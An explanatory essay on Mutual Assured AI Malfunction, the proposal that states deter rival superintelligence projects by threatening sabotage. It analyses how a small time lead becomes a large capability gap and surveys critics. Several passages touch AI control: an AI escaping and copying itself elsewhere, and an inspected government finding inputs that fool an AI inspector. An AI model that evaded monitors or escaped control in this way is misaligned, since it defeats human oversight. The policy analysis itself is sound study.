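# Mutual Sabotage Deterrence and the Assumption That AI Leads Stay Small and Observable

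## Deterrence, superintelligence and what a lead is

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop advanced artificial intelligence. A state that seeks sole control of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation is meant to stop it from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the idea and modelled it on the Cold War nuclear standoff. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

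Deterring someone means discouraging them from an act by making it look worse to them than leaving things as they are. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how this works. The deterring state makes known a red line, meaning a development that would make it respond, and threatens harm if the line is crossed. The other side must believe that the deterring state can carry out the threat and that it will, even though doing so would probably hurt the deterring state too. Because deterrence depends on these beliefs, a secret weapon doesn't deter anyone, but a bluff works until the other side sees through it.

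### Mutual assured destruction

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. This makes a first strike pointless, because the victim's surviving weapons will destroy the attacker. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) called the American half of this condition an "assured-destruction capability". He said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, with an average yield above one megaton, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. By those figures, the Soviet Union could have destroyed four-fifths of the alert force in a surprise attack and still suffered that damage, provided the remaining weapons got through.

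McNamara called the opposite condition a first-strike capability. He used the term for the ability to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces by striking first, not just the ability to strike first. A state with that ability could attack without being destroyed in return, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

The size of an arsenal matters less than whether it would survive an attack. Albert Wohlstetter argued this at the RAND Corporation in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), when many people believed that nuclear weapons had made major war almost impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, an attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even if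 they were kept at ten separate bases in heavily reinforced shelters, he put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack aimed at it at around one in a million. A threat to retaliate works only if the force is affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survives the attack, receives an order to retaliate, reaches enemy territory, gets past the defences there, and destroys targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

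A vulnerable force can even invite the attack it was meant to prevent. A lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) gives the example of the American B-17 bombers stationed in the Philippines in 1941 to deter Japan. They were lined up for a quick take-off when Japanese aircraft attacked them on the ground.

Wohlstetter also complained about what he called "Western-preferred Soviet strategies". Analysts kept assuming that Soviet bombers would attack in a mass over the Arctic, through the radar line, with plenty of warning. A sensible Soviet planner would have avoided that attack because it was the one the West was best placed to detect.

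Keeping both sides vulnerable also took some effort. A good enough missile defence could have let one superpower strike first and then shoot down any missiles fired in return, so the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited such defences. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the treaty as a precedent and want states to agree not to fortify their AI datacentres.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, though, sabotage has a deadline. A submarine can fire an hour or a day after an attack, and the threat is about as frightening either way. Sabotage has to work before the rival's AI project succeeds, and may be worth nothing after that. The size and speed of a lead therefore matter much more here than they did under MAD.

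### Denial and punishment

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an opponent. In deterrence by denial, the defender persuades the opponent that an act will fail. In deterrence by punishment, the defender persuades the opponent that the harm from retaliation will outweigh the gains, even if the act succeeds.

Cold War Europe had both deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. NATO's armies in West Germany provided denial, to the extent that they could stop a Soviet invasion on the ground. The American nuclear arsenal provided punishment. Launching it would not have saved Western Europe's cities, but it would have destroyed the Soviet Union as a functioning country and so made the conquest worthless to it. In practice the two kinds of deterrence overlapped. For long periods NATO's ground forces were too weak to hold off a full-scale attack, but they still ruled out a quick, easy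 seizure of territory and made any war more likely to turn nuclear.

Denial has a reputation as the more dependable of the two. Troops in the path of an invasion are hard to misread, whereas a state that has promised punishment may lose its nerve when the moment comes. (Europeans spent decades wondering whether an American president would really sacrifice New York for Paris.)

MAIM relies mainly on denial, because the sabotage is meant to make the project fail. MIRI points out that the proposal's most drastic responses, attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI, amount to punishment. A threat of denial deters roughly in proportion to its chance of working, so a state that expects sabotage to delay it by a few months, with the prize still available afterward, might well press on. If denial is that weak, the threat needs punishment to back it up, which brings the risk of a wider war.

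### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack is an attack on an enemy who seems about to attack. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai desert. A preventive attack responds to a more distant threat, when the attacker expects the balance of power to shift against it and would rather fight now than later on worse terms. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and no attack was under way, but Israel feared what Iraq might do once it had a bomb.

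International law generally accepts a pre-emptive attack as self-defence, but not a preventive one. Some legal scholars would relax the rule for a state that is about to lose its last chance to stop a threat, which is how the Osirak raid looks from the Israeli side. The two kinds of attack also differ in practice, because a state that pre-empts needs to know what its enemy is about to do, which it may be able to learn from troop movements, while a state that attacks preventively relies on a forecast of its rival's capabilities and intentions some years from now.

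Governments have considered acting on such forecasts before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases show that leaders consider preventive attack when a rival is about to gain a frightening weapon, but they are poor evidence that leaders go through with it.

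Sabotage of an AI project would be preventive in this sense, because the state building superintelligence has attacked nobody and might never do so. Hendrycks and colleagues use the accurate term, "preventive sabotage", when they define MAIM, but elsewhere they describe a large government AI facility as vulnerable to "preemptive attack".

### Superintelligence and decisive advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the term "superintelligence" to the more familiar "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), an imprecise label for AI that matches humans in all areas. They argue that AI gains abilities unevenly, so a system might master calculus well before it can drive a car, and there is no clear date when AGI is achieved. They would rather watch for particular dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without people.

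An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human researchers. When AI is used as an assistant, people still direct the work. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. In principle, 10,000 copies of it would do the work of a million researchers. Progress would not necessarily speed up a millionfold, because research also requires experiments, which take chips and time. But even a tenfold overall speed-up, they observe, would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, and the process does not soon level off, the result could be what they call an "intelligence explosion", following the mathematician I. J. Good.

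Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. A recursion is the most commonly discussed process that could make this happen quickly, but it could also stall before AI reached superintelligence.

Rivals fear that a takeoff will end in a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, defines it as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The entry adds that the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also says that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may also need to be safe from attack, now and later. This was more or less the position under MAD, when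 each side could ruin the other but neither could give the other orders.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar line between two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most contests while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly", their term for decisive strategic advantage, would remove the nuclear deterrent as well. AI might make the oceans transparent enough to find missile submarines, pinpoint mobile launchers on land, or make an effective missile defence possible. Each of these would threaten the survival or delivery of a retaliatory force, at one of Wohlstetter's hurdles. In McNamara's terms, the leader would have a first-strike capability.

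*Against racing to AGI* (2025) traces the incentive for mutual sabotage to two fears, that an opponent will gain a decisive strategic advantage and that advanced AI is dangerous in itself. A state that fears subjugation cares a great deal about how far ahead its rival is, and how far ahead it will be by the time anyone acts. But a state that thinks a recursion anywhere could escape human control and kill everyone has a reason to stop even one that is only a week ahead of its own work.

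### Time lead and capability gap

"Six months ahead" can refer to two different quantities. A time lead is how many months the follower takes to reach a capability after the leader does. A capability gap is how far apart the two are on a given date, measured here in months of progress at the ordinary pace. The two numbers are equal while both sides advance at that pace.

Suppose two states are developing AI at the ordinary pace, and one is six months behind the other. On 1 January the leader's AI systems take over its research, and its progress speeds up tenfold, the figure from *Superintelligence Strategy*. The follower continues at the ordinary pace until 1 July, when it reaches the level the leader had on 1 January. Then its progress speeds up tenfold too.

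The time lead stays at six months, because the follower can always do what the leader could do six months earlier. But the capability gap, measured in ordinary progress, grows from six months in January to five years by 1 July. By then the leader has worked for six months at ten times the ordinary pace, while the follower is only just reaching the point where the leader was in January. The gap will widen further if the leader's research keeps getting faster.

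A lead can stay constant in time while growing quickly in capability. In this example, a spy who reported in April that the follower was "still six months behind" would be correct about the time lead, but the report could be disastrous because the capability gap would already be 33 months. The gap would grow at a different rate under other assumptions, and a real time lead would not stay this constant. The follower might steal the leader's model and catch up, or the leader might use its new systems to slow the follower down.

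Much therefore depends on the threat of sabotage. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that a state cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line, that its rival can monitor that line, and that the threatened consequences outweigh the possible gain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that security must be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to monitor and damage each other's projects. Like Wohlstetter's bombers, a would-be saboteur has several hurdles to clear. It has to notice the project, understand what it has noticed, decide to act, reach the target and do enough damage to matter. During a takeoff, the lead grows while the saboteur works through these steps. A racing state also has no reason to choose the approach its rivals could detect most easily. What size, visibility and speed must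 a lead have for the threat of sabotage to deter?

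## The proposal that rivals would sabotage a race to superintelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues argue mainly from the motives of states, and they mention the size and speed of leads only in passing. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could threaten the survival of every other state.
2. A state that built a superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger every state, including itself.
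3. Rivals therefore have reason to disable such a project whichever outcome they expect, and they have the means.
4. A state that understands this will not start one.

### Why rivals would want to stop the project

States fear a rival's sole possession of superintelligence partly because it could produce particular weapons, such as a missile defence that works. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put more weight on the pace of weapons development. A state with superhuman scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, so a rival that countered one would soon face another. States tolerate ordinary military inferiority because it is damaging but bearable. Hendrycks and Khoja think this kind would be unbearable, and that promises of peaceful use wouldn't reassure rivals. In their example, Russia would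 take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

Hendrycks argues that a government could be relaxed about a rival's superintelligence only if it bet that humanity has more or less reached the limits of technology, so that extra intelligence would produce no destabilising breakthroughs (podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). He doubts that governments will take that bet.

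The fear of lost control arises because, in a recursion, AI systems would have wide freedom to design their successors with very little human supervision. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to alarm even a state's allies, since a system that escaped control would threaten them too.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, combines the two fears into a dilemma in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025). A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control of it, and either outcome endangers its rivals. A rival therefore has a reason to sabotage the project without having to work out which outcome is coming.

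The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that the project falls short. If recursive self-improvement stalls, the saboteur will have attacked a nuclear power over a system that was never going to threaten anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. That seems right as a reason to prepare for sabotage, but it is a weaker reason to carry it out, because the attacker faces the consequences even if its fear was mistaken.

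Rivals could also respond by trying to catch up. Hendrycks announced the paper in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), and one reader objected in a comment that China would do better to spend more on its own developers. The reader argued that if the Chinese company DeepSeek could almost equal OpenAI with fewer resources, giving it more was safer than sabotage, which might fail and bring retaliation. This alternative looks best when the lead is small, since a rival three months behind may hope to catch up. A rival three years behind has little to lose by giving up on the race and trying to stop it.

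The proposal's wording leaves some doubt about how likely an attack is. According to the paper, states "may threaten to sabotage" rival projects. In the LessWrong post, states "may preventively sabotage" such projects, and Hendrycks goes on to write that a US government project to build superintelligence "would be destructively sabotaged".

### From expecting sabotage to holding back

A state that fully expects sabotage might still go ahead with its AI programme. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his co-authors argue that a state would lose roughly as much by halting its programme as it would from a successful attack. By that reasoning, it may as well try. The difficulty comes from relying on denial, which threatens to stop the programme but adds little further penalty for trying.

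Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state would lose more by trying to race than this objection suggests. It would have to divert a lot of money from research to protecting its project. If rivals tied their threats specifically to an intelligence recursion, the state might choose a less dangerous method of development. If it refused to negotiate and continued despite repeated warnings and minor attacks, it would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could justify harsher measures.

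They conclude that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. This is a much more modest claim than that MAIM creates a standoff in which no state dares to try to build it. Slowing a racing state would help its rivals, but how much depends on whether the delay is long enough for them to catch up or negotiate.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a ranking of hostile acts by severity. It allows a state to begin with mild measures and go further only if they fail. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder for AI that runs roughly as follows:

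- Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and where.
- Covert sabotage. Insiders might tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, which are the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers might quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly.
- Open cyberattacks, for example on a datacentre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
- Physical attacks on datacentres, which they think would probably be unnecessary.
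- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The proposal's model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. AI training is a tempting target for similar attacks because its results are hard to predict even without interference, so a spoiled training run can look like bad luck.

Sabotage that looks like an accident helps a state delay its rival without starting a fight, but it is a weak deterrent. A developer who blames a software bug for a failed run learns nothing about the dangers of racing. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the victim doesn't need to know who attacked it, since the general risk of sabotage can also deter. But the victim must at least suspect that it was attacked.

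Climbing the ladder also takes time. Against a construction project that lasts several years, a saboteur has time to try something mild, wait to see whether it worked, and then try something harsher. But if a recursion has already begun and the leader's systems are improving every week, this gradual approach may use up the time in which an attack would matter. The saboteur would then have to start near the top of the ladder, with the acts most likely to cause a war.

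### The example of an American Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues developed their proposal partly in response to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They imagine the government moving AI chips and leading researchers to a compound in the desert to reach superintelligence first. They object that China would not wait for the result, and that the compound would be "easily observed by satellite" and open to attack.

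Secrecy would fail for other reasons too. Hendrycks told Frazier that people would notice if several hundred top researchers suddenly went missing. Rival countries could put pressure on the many researchers at American companies who have family there, and many of these researchers would not get a security clearance. Excluding them all would make a government's project more secure but much worse.

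This is a convincing case against that plan. It applies less to leads in general, because a desert compound is about the most conspicuous way to pursue superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. A company could begin one in datacentres it already owns, which rivals have been photographing for years. If it moved chips from serving customers to research, a satellite would show the same buildings and perhaps little change in the power they drew.

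### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM can arise without a treaty, as long as states recognise their situation. They still recommend a good deal of work to maintain the standoff, because it can also break down on its own.

The proposal's most basic recommendation is that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another. Each side should know that the others are ready to sabotage a dangerous project, and roughly how, so that it doesn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Another recommendation is that states build up their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that leaders have an option short of missiles.

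The proposal calls for datacentres to be built far from cities. This resembles the Cold War idea of "city avoidance", which meant aiming weapons at military bases instead of populations. Hendrycks explained to Frazier that the cheapest way to stop a datacentre may be to disable the power plant that supplies it. If the same plant supplies a city, the attack also cuts off power to many people who have nothing to do with AI, and their government will find it much harder to respond calmly.

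The recommendation that most directly concerns leads is to leave datacentres unfortified. A state that began to harden its facilities could alarm its rivals even if the work was likely to fail, since they would wonder what it was for and might attack before it was finished. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks takes a similar view of computer security. He wants AI developers to keep out terrorists and disloyal employees, but he thinks keeping out a superpower's intelligence service is much less important and extremely hard.

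A commenter on that post doubted that anyone could stop at this halfway level. The measures that keep terrorists from stealing a model overlap with those that keep out a foreign state, and AI systems good at mathematics and programming make it easier to rewrite software and prove it secure. If the commenter is right, developers might close off the routes for sabotage through good ordinary security, without any government deciding to break the standoff.

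Inspections are meant to distinguish dangerous projects from harmless ones. Most datacentres run services for ordinary customers, and a state relying on espionage alone might attack one by mistake. Hendrycks suggests round-the-clock cameras that reveal tampering, physical visits, and records of who owns which chips. More speculatively, an AI system could examine a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was complying, so that the inspecting state learned no secrets. He expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand such access.

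The commenter who doubted the halfway level of security also saw a problem with the AI inspector. The inspected state would control all the data the inspector saw. It would probably also insist on studying the inspector beforehand, which would let it look for inputs that fooled the inspector. The scheme would therefore need an AI system that could resist deception by a government with a strong motive and plenty of time to prepare.

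### How the standoff is meant to end

Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to ban superintelligence permanently. In their conclusion, they say that if humanity eventually attempts a recursion, it should proceed slowly, with long preparation and close supervision, and without the pressure of a race. Hendrycks told Frazier that states might accept such a project if it came with clear benefit-sharing or was "something more multilateral". Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off a destabilising project "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

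On this view, deterrence helps make cooperation possible. Wary governments would not agree to a halt they could not verify or enforce, and MAIM gives them a reason to develop ways to do both.

AI would keep improving in the meantime, however. Hendrycks said in the interview that he didn't expect companies to halt voluntarily and assumes they will compete as fast as they can. Countries would still compete over chips, robots and drones, and would refrain only from the final bid for superintelligence. So the most capable AI that everyone tolerates would keep getting closer to the AI that could run a recursion. A ban on the last step is easy to monitor while that step is large, but after several more years of progress, taking it might only require giving existing systems a new task.

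### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues use MAIM both to describe how states already behave and to recommend how they should behave. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default, the situation that the AI superpowers are already in. Hendrycks was more cautious elsewhere that month. He wrote in the LessWrong post that the world was "already approaching" such a dynamic, and he told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later. He denied that China was currently discussing any of this.

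The cautious version fits the facts better. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade of research in a year or a month. Both would presumably talk less about such gains if they expected Chinese or Russian sabotage in response. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, citing the journalist Robert Wright, raised the point that if superintelligence was as near as forecasts suggested, a rational adversary should have been sabotaging American projects by early 2025, and none seemed to be.

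The absence of attacks proves little by itself. Rivals may not believe in superintelligence, may be waiting for a clearer sign, or may find it more useful to steal American work than to wreck it. But without attacks, MAIM remains a forecast of what governments will do once they take superintelligence seriously. Hendrycks expects this to happen as AI becomes more prominent. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies and military hackers will prepare anyway, because their job is to spy on a rival's technology and plan how to disrupt it.

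The meaning of "MAIM" also changed within six months. In the original paper, MAIM was the default. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption" and using MAIM for the more orderly arrangement they want to replace it with. This change makes the proposal easier to defend against the charge that it would cause wars, since the danger of war is now attributed to the race itself. It also means that states would have to build MAIM.

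In recommending MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve the threat of sabotage and manage it carefully, but deny that they are calling for attacks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the centre's advocacy arm, has urged policymakers to put the whole strategy into practice. An early commenter on LessWrong praised the paper's candour but complained that it kept presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, as if to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

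The complaint affects whether states should follow the advice to leave their datacentres exposed. If rivals are certain to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, a state loses little by following it, because fortifying the datacentres would only bring the attack sooner. If sabotage is not certain, a state that follows the advice leaves a valuable industry open to attack and must hope that its rivals leave theirs exposed too.

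Rehman and his co-authors object to the recommendation on other grounds, calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the attempt to dominate everyone else, which a state might reasonably regard as an act of war, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their reply is persuasive where the attempt is obvious. But a government that wanted superintelligence for medicine and economic growth would need much the same chips, researchers and training runs as one that wanted to rule the world, so its rivals would have to guess its aim. The argument has continued, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the proposal and its critics as holding "different views".

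### What the argument assumes about leads

The threat works only if a rival can still strike when it realises what is happening. The paper only implies this. Hendrycks came closest to stating it in the interview, when he explained why the United States could not simply race ahead: "We can't assume that one will have a substantial lead over the other." He thought the United States and China were roughly tied in most respects, though the United States had an advantage in chips.

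However, a country with no advanced AI can still attack a rival's project with hackers and missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might go to war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A saboteur does need the leader's project to be still some way from the point where it could survive an attack or the leader could use it to defeat the attackers. A small time lead is reassuring only if that point is further off than the lead makes it seem.

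Hendrycks and colleagues assume that large projects are visible, as the remark about satellites shows. They have further grounds for assuming this about American projects. Hendrycks described the United States to Frazier as "basically an open book" and thought that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack, the messaging software that AI companies use, could let a spy read almost everything. He also said that the United States should improve its spying on foreign projects, which suggests that it sees less of them than it would like. Deterrence is hardly mutual if one side can read the other's messages while the other has to guess. Jason Ross Arnold argues more generally in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

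The speed of a recursion matters just as much. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it could produce a decade of progress in a year, and in the interview Hendrycks described a state starting a process that might give it superintelligence "say a year later". David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objected that a recursion might take days or weeks and leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja gave their clearest statement on speed in reply, saying that most projections put it at "months to years", which they consider plenty of time.

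This is a very wide range. In three years, a government could investigate, negotiate, threaten and then attack, but its analysts might need three months just to agree on what they were seeing. A saboteur may also have less time than the estimate suggests, because it covers the time until superintelligence, and sabotage has to happen before the project can withstand it. AI well short of superintelligence might already be good enough at cyberdefence to protect the project.

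The paper's most explicit assumption is that sabotage is easy, and its abstract bases deterrence on the "relative ease" of disabling an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also argue that security at most companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. In their view, protecting all this would take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on the race.

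Each of these describes AI development as it was in 2025, and AI itself may change some of them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and tighter security could make covert sabotage steadily harder. If cyberattacks became less effective, the threat would depend on missiles alone, and a state facing a suspicious project would have to choose between doing nothing and bombing it.

These assumptions are in tension. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could carry the leader to superintelligence and leave its rivals "in the dust". Their case for MAIM depends on this, because rivals would otherwise have no reason to take such a drastic step. But it also requires the leader to pull away slowly enough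 for somebody to stop it. The range of speeds that would frighten governments and still leave them time to intervene may be narrow.

### When the size of the lead does not matter

Rivals fear that another state will be the only one with superintelligence, and this fear grows with that state's lead. The fear that a project will lose control of its AI applies equally to a project that is only a week ahead and to one that is behind. A state that took the risk of losing control seriously would want to stop a careless follower as well as a leader, and it would have to restrain its own developers too.

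This motive therefore depends on how dangerous leaders believe AI to be, not on any estimate of who is winning. Hendrycks told Frazier that he put the chance of AI turning out extremely badly for everyone at about 50 per cent, down from 80 per cent some years earlier. A president who shared that estimate would have ample reason to act, while one who thought the danger was science fiction would act only out of fear of falling behind.

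The fear of losing control doesn't make sabotage any easier either. A government that wants to prevent an escape still has to notice the recursive self-improvement and act before even the state that built the AI loses control of it. Destroying the datacentre afterwards might achieve nothing if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

### MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage"

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, describes four possible futures for AI, including a similar arrangement called "Threat of Sabotage". Barnett and Scher agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that it may be the default. They examine the idea sceptically because they prefer an international system for halting dangerous AI development.

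In their version, the threat of interference holds AI development at a low level everywhere. This is stricter than the regime Hendrycks described, in which companies keep competing and only the bid for superintelligence is forbidden. It would leave a wider margin between the AI that states permit and the AI they fear, but it would cost much more, since every country would have to give up AI that it could profitably build.

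Barnett and Scher make the stability of the regime depend on three things:

- Visibility, meaning how well states can see each other's AI projects.
- Sabotage capability, meaning how well they can disrupt them.
- Breakout time, a term from nuclear policy, meaning how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level.

States have to detect and respond to a violation in less than the breakout time. Whether a lead of a few months is dangerous therefore depends on how quickly rivals can act. If they need six weeks to notice a project and another six to disable it, they have ample time when the breakout time is a year, but not enough when it is two months.

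Hendrycks and colleagues mostly take it as given that AI development is visible to rivals and vulnerable to sabotage, and they argue that states should take care to keep it that way. Barnett and Scher think visibility and vulnerability are probably high while advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. A large training run is relatively easy to sabotage. If a developer could reach a dangerous capability by training an existing model a little further, rivals might get no warning.

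They also ask whether sabotage would work more than once. Each attack reveals a method, and the victim repairs the weakness, so attackers might eventually run out of usable methods. Governments are slow and might not prepare their methods in time. They cite sabotage of the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, but note that states have mostly carried out such attacks in wartime, and that destroying a datacentre would go far beyond anything in current relations between the United States and China.

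Barnett and Scher's remedies go further than inspections. States could lengthen breakout times by dismantling datacentres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Treaty of 1922, and could agree not to put datacentres in bunkers or submarines. The two even ask what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like. With enough of these measures, the regime would resemble the international halt they prefer.

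Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under Threat of Sabotage as high, the same as for an American race for dominance. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium, compared with high for the race, because development would be slower. Even states that trusted each other not to seek dominance, they add, might still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

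Breakout time is the hardest of the three conditions to secure. Barnett and Scher warn that if AI systems can already automate AI research, a state might break out very quickly even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete their best systems and go back to weaker ones, and each would have to convince the others that it had not kept a copy.

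## How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

With a tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead grows into a five-year gap. This is one case of a general formula that depends only on the time lead, *L*, in months, and the speed-up, *s*, which is how many months of ordinary progress the leader makes in each month once its recursion has begun.

Time here runs from the day the leader's recursion begins, and capability is measured in months of ordinary progress from the leader's level on that day. The leader therefore starts at 0, and a follower *L* months behind starts at −*L*.

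1. After *t* months the leader has reached *s* × *t*.
2. The follower, still at the ordinary pace, has reached *t* − *L*.
3. The gap between them is *L* + (*s* − 1) × *t*. It starts at *L* and widens by *s* − 1 months every month.
4. When *t* equals *L*, the follower reaches 0 and begins its own recursion. The gap is now *s* × *L*.
5. Both sides then advance at the same faster pace, so the gap stays at *s* × *L*.

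| Time lead (*L*) | Speed-up (*s*) | Gap doubles after | Gap peaks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | about 3 weeks | 60 months |
| 6 months | 3 | 3 months | 18 months |
| 2 months | 10 | about 1 week | 20 months |

A two-month lead with a tenfold speed-up produces a slightly larger gap than a six-month lead with a threefold one. To judge the danger, a government therefore needs to know both how many months ahead its rival is and the size of the speed-up.

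The tenfold figure comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who imagine a decade of progress in a year. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a remark by Sam Altman that includes a faster case, a decade of progress in a month. That would be a 120-fold speed-up, which would turn a six-month lead into a gap of 60 years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives some idea of what 60 months of progress means. The research group Epoch AI calculates it by combining the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that pace, 60 months of progress adds about 70 points. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Anthropic's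 Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The leader in this example would therefore be further ahead of its rival than Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-4, a gap of about 48 points.

### Changing the assumptions

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the speed-up arrives in one step, stays constant afterwards and is the same for both sides, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

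If the follower retraces the leader's path *L* months later, the gap in capability on any date equals the progress the leader made in the previous *L* months. This holds even if the leader's pace changes.

Suppose the pace keeps rising because each generation of AI is better at designing the next. The leader works at 10 times the ordinary pace for two months, 20 times for the next two and 40 times for the two after that. It makes 20 + 40 + 80 = 140 months of ordinary progress in half a year, so the gap is nearly 12 years when a follower six months behind begins its own recursion. The gap then keeps doubling every two months, even though the follower speeds up on the same schedule, whereas with a constant speed-up it would stop growing at this point.

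Research may also get harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose the tenfold pace lasts only until the leader has made 30 months of ordinary progress, and then drops back to normal. The leader gets there in three months, and the gap is then 33 months. It stays that size until the follower starts its own recursion in month six. Three months later, the follower has made the same 30 months of progress and is six months behind again. The outcome therefore depends on what the leader could do while its lead was large.

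Nobody knows which of these paths a real recursion would follow. Diminishing returns would help the follower most if they set in early. If they set in only after ten years' worth of progress, the gap would have peaked at 60 months by the time the leader slowed down.

### Less computing power for the follower

The follower may not be able to match the leader's speed-up. In a recursion, AI systems running on chips do the research, so a state with fewer chips can run fewer researchers and fewer experiments.

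Suppose the leader speeds up tenfold and the follower later speeds up only fivefold. The gap is still 60 months of progress when the follower speeds up, but it then widens by five months of progress every month and reaches 90 half a year later. The time lead also grows, because the follower takes 12 months to cover the ground the leader covered in its first six, and so gets there a year after the leader.

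Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. These figures overstate the difference between any two projects, because the American chips are divided among several companies, which use many of them to serve customers. China has stayed within months of the United States despite having fewer chips, so progress can't be simply proportional to chips. But a follower can save a great deal of computing power by copying methods already shown to work, and its ability to do so depends on how much of the leader's work it can see.

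### Leakage of ideas

Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, hiring their staff and studying their products. They can also use distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Theft of the model itself would be a much more abrupt leak.

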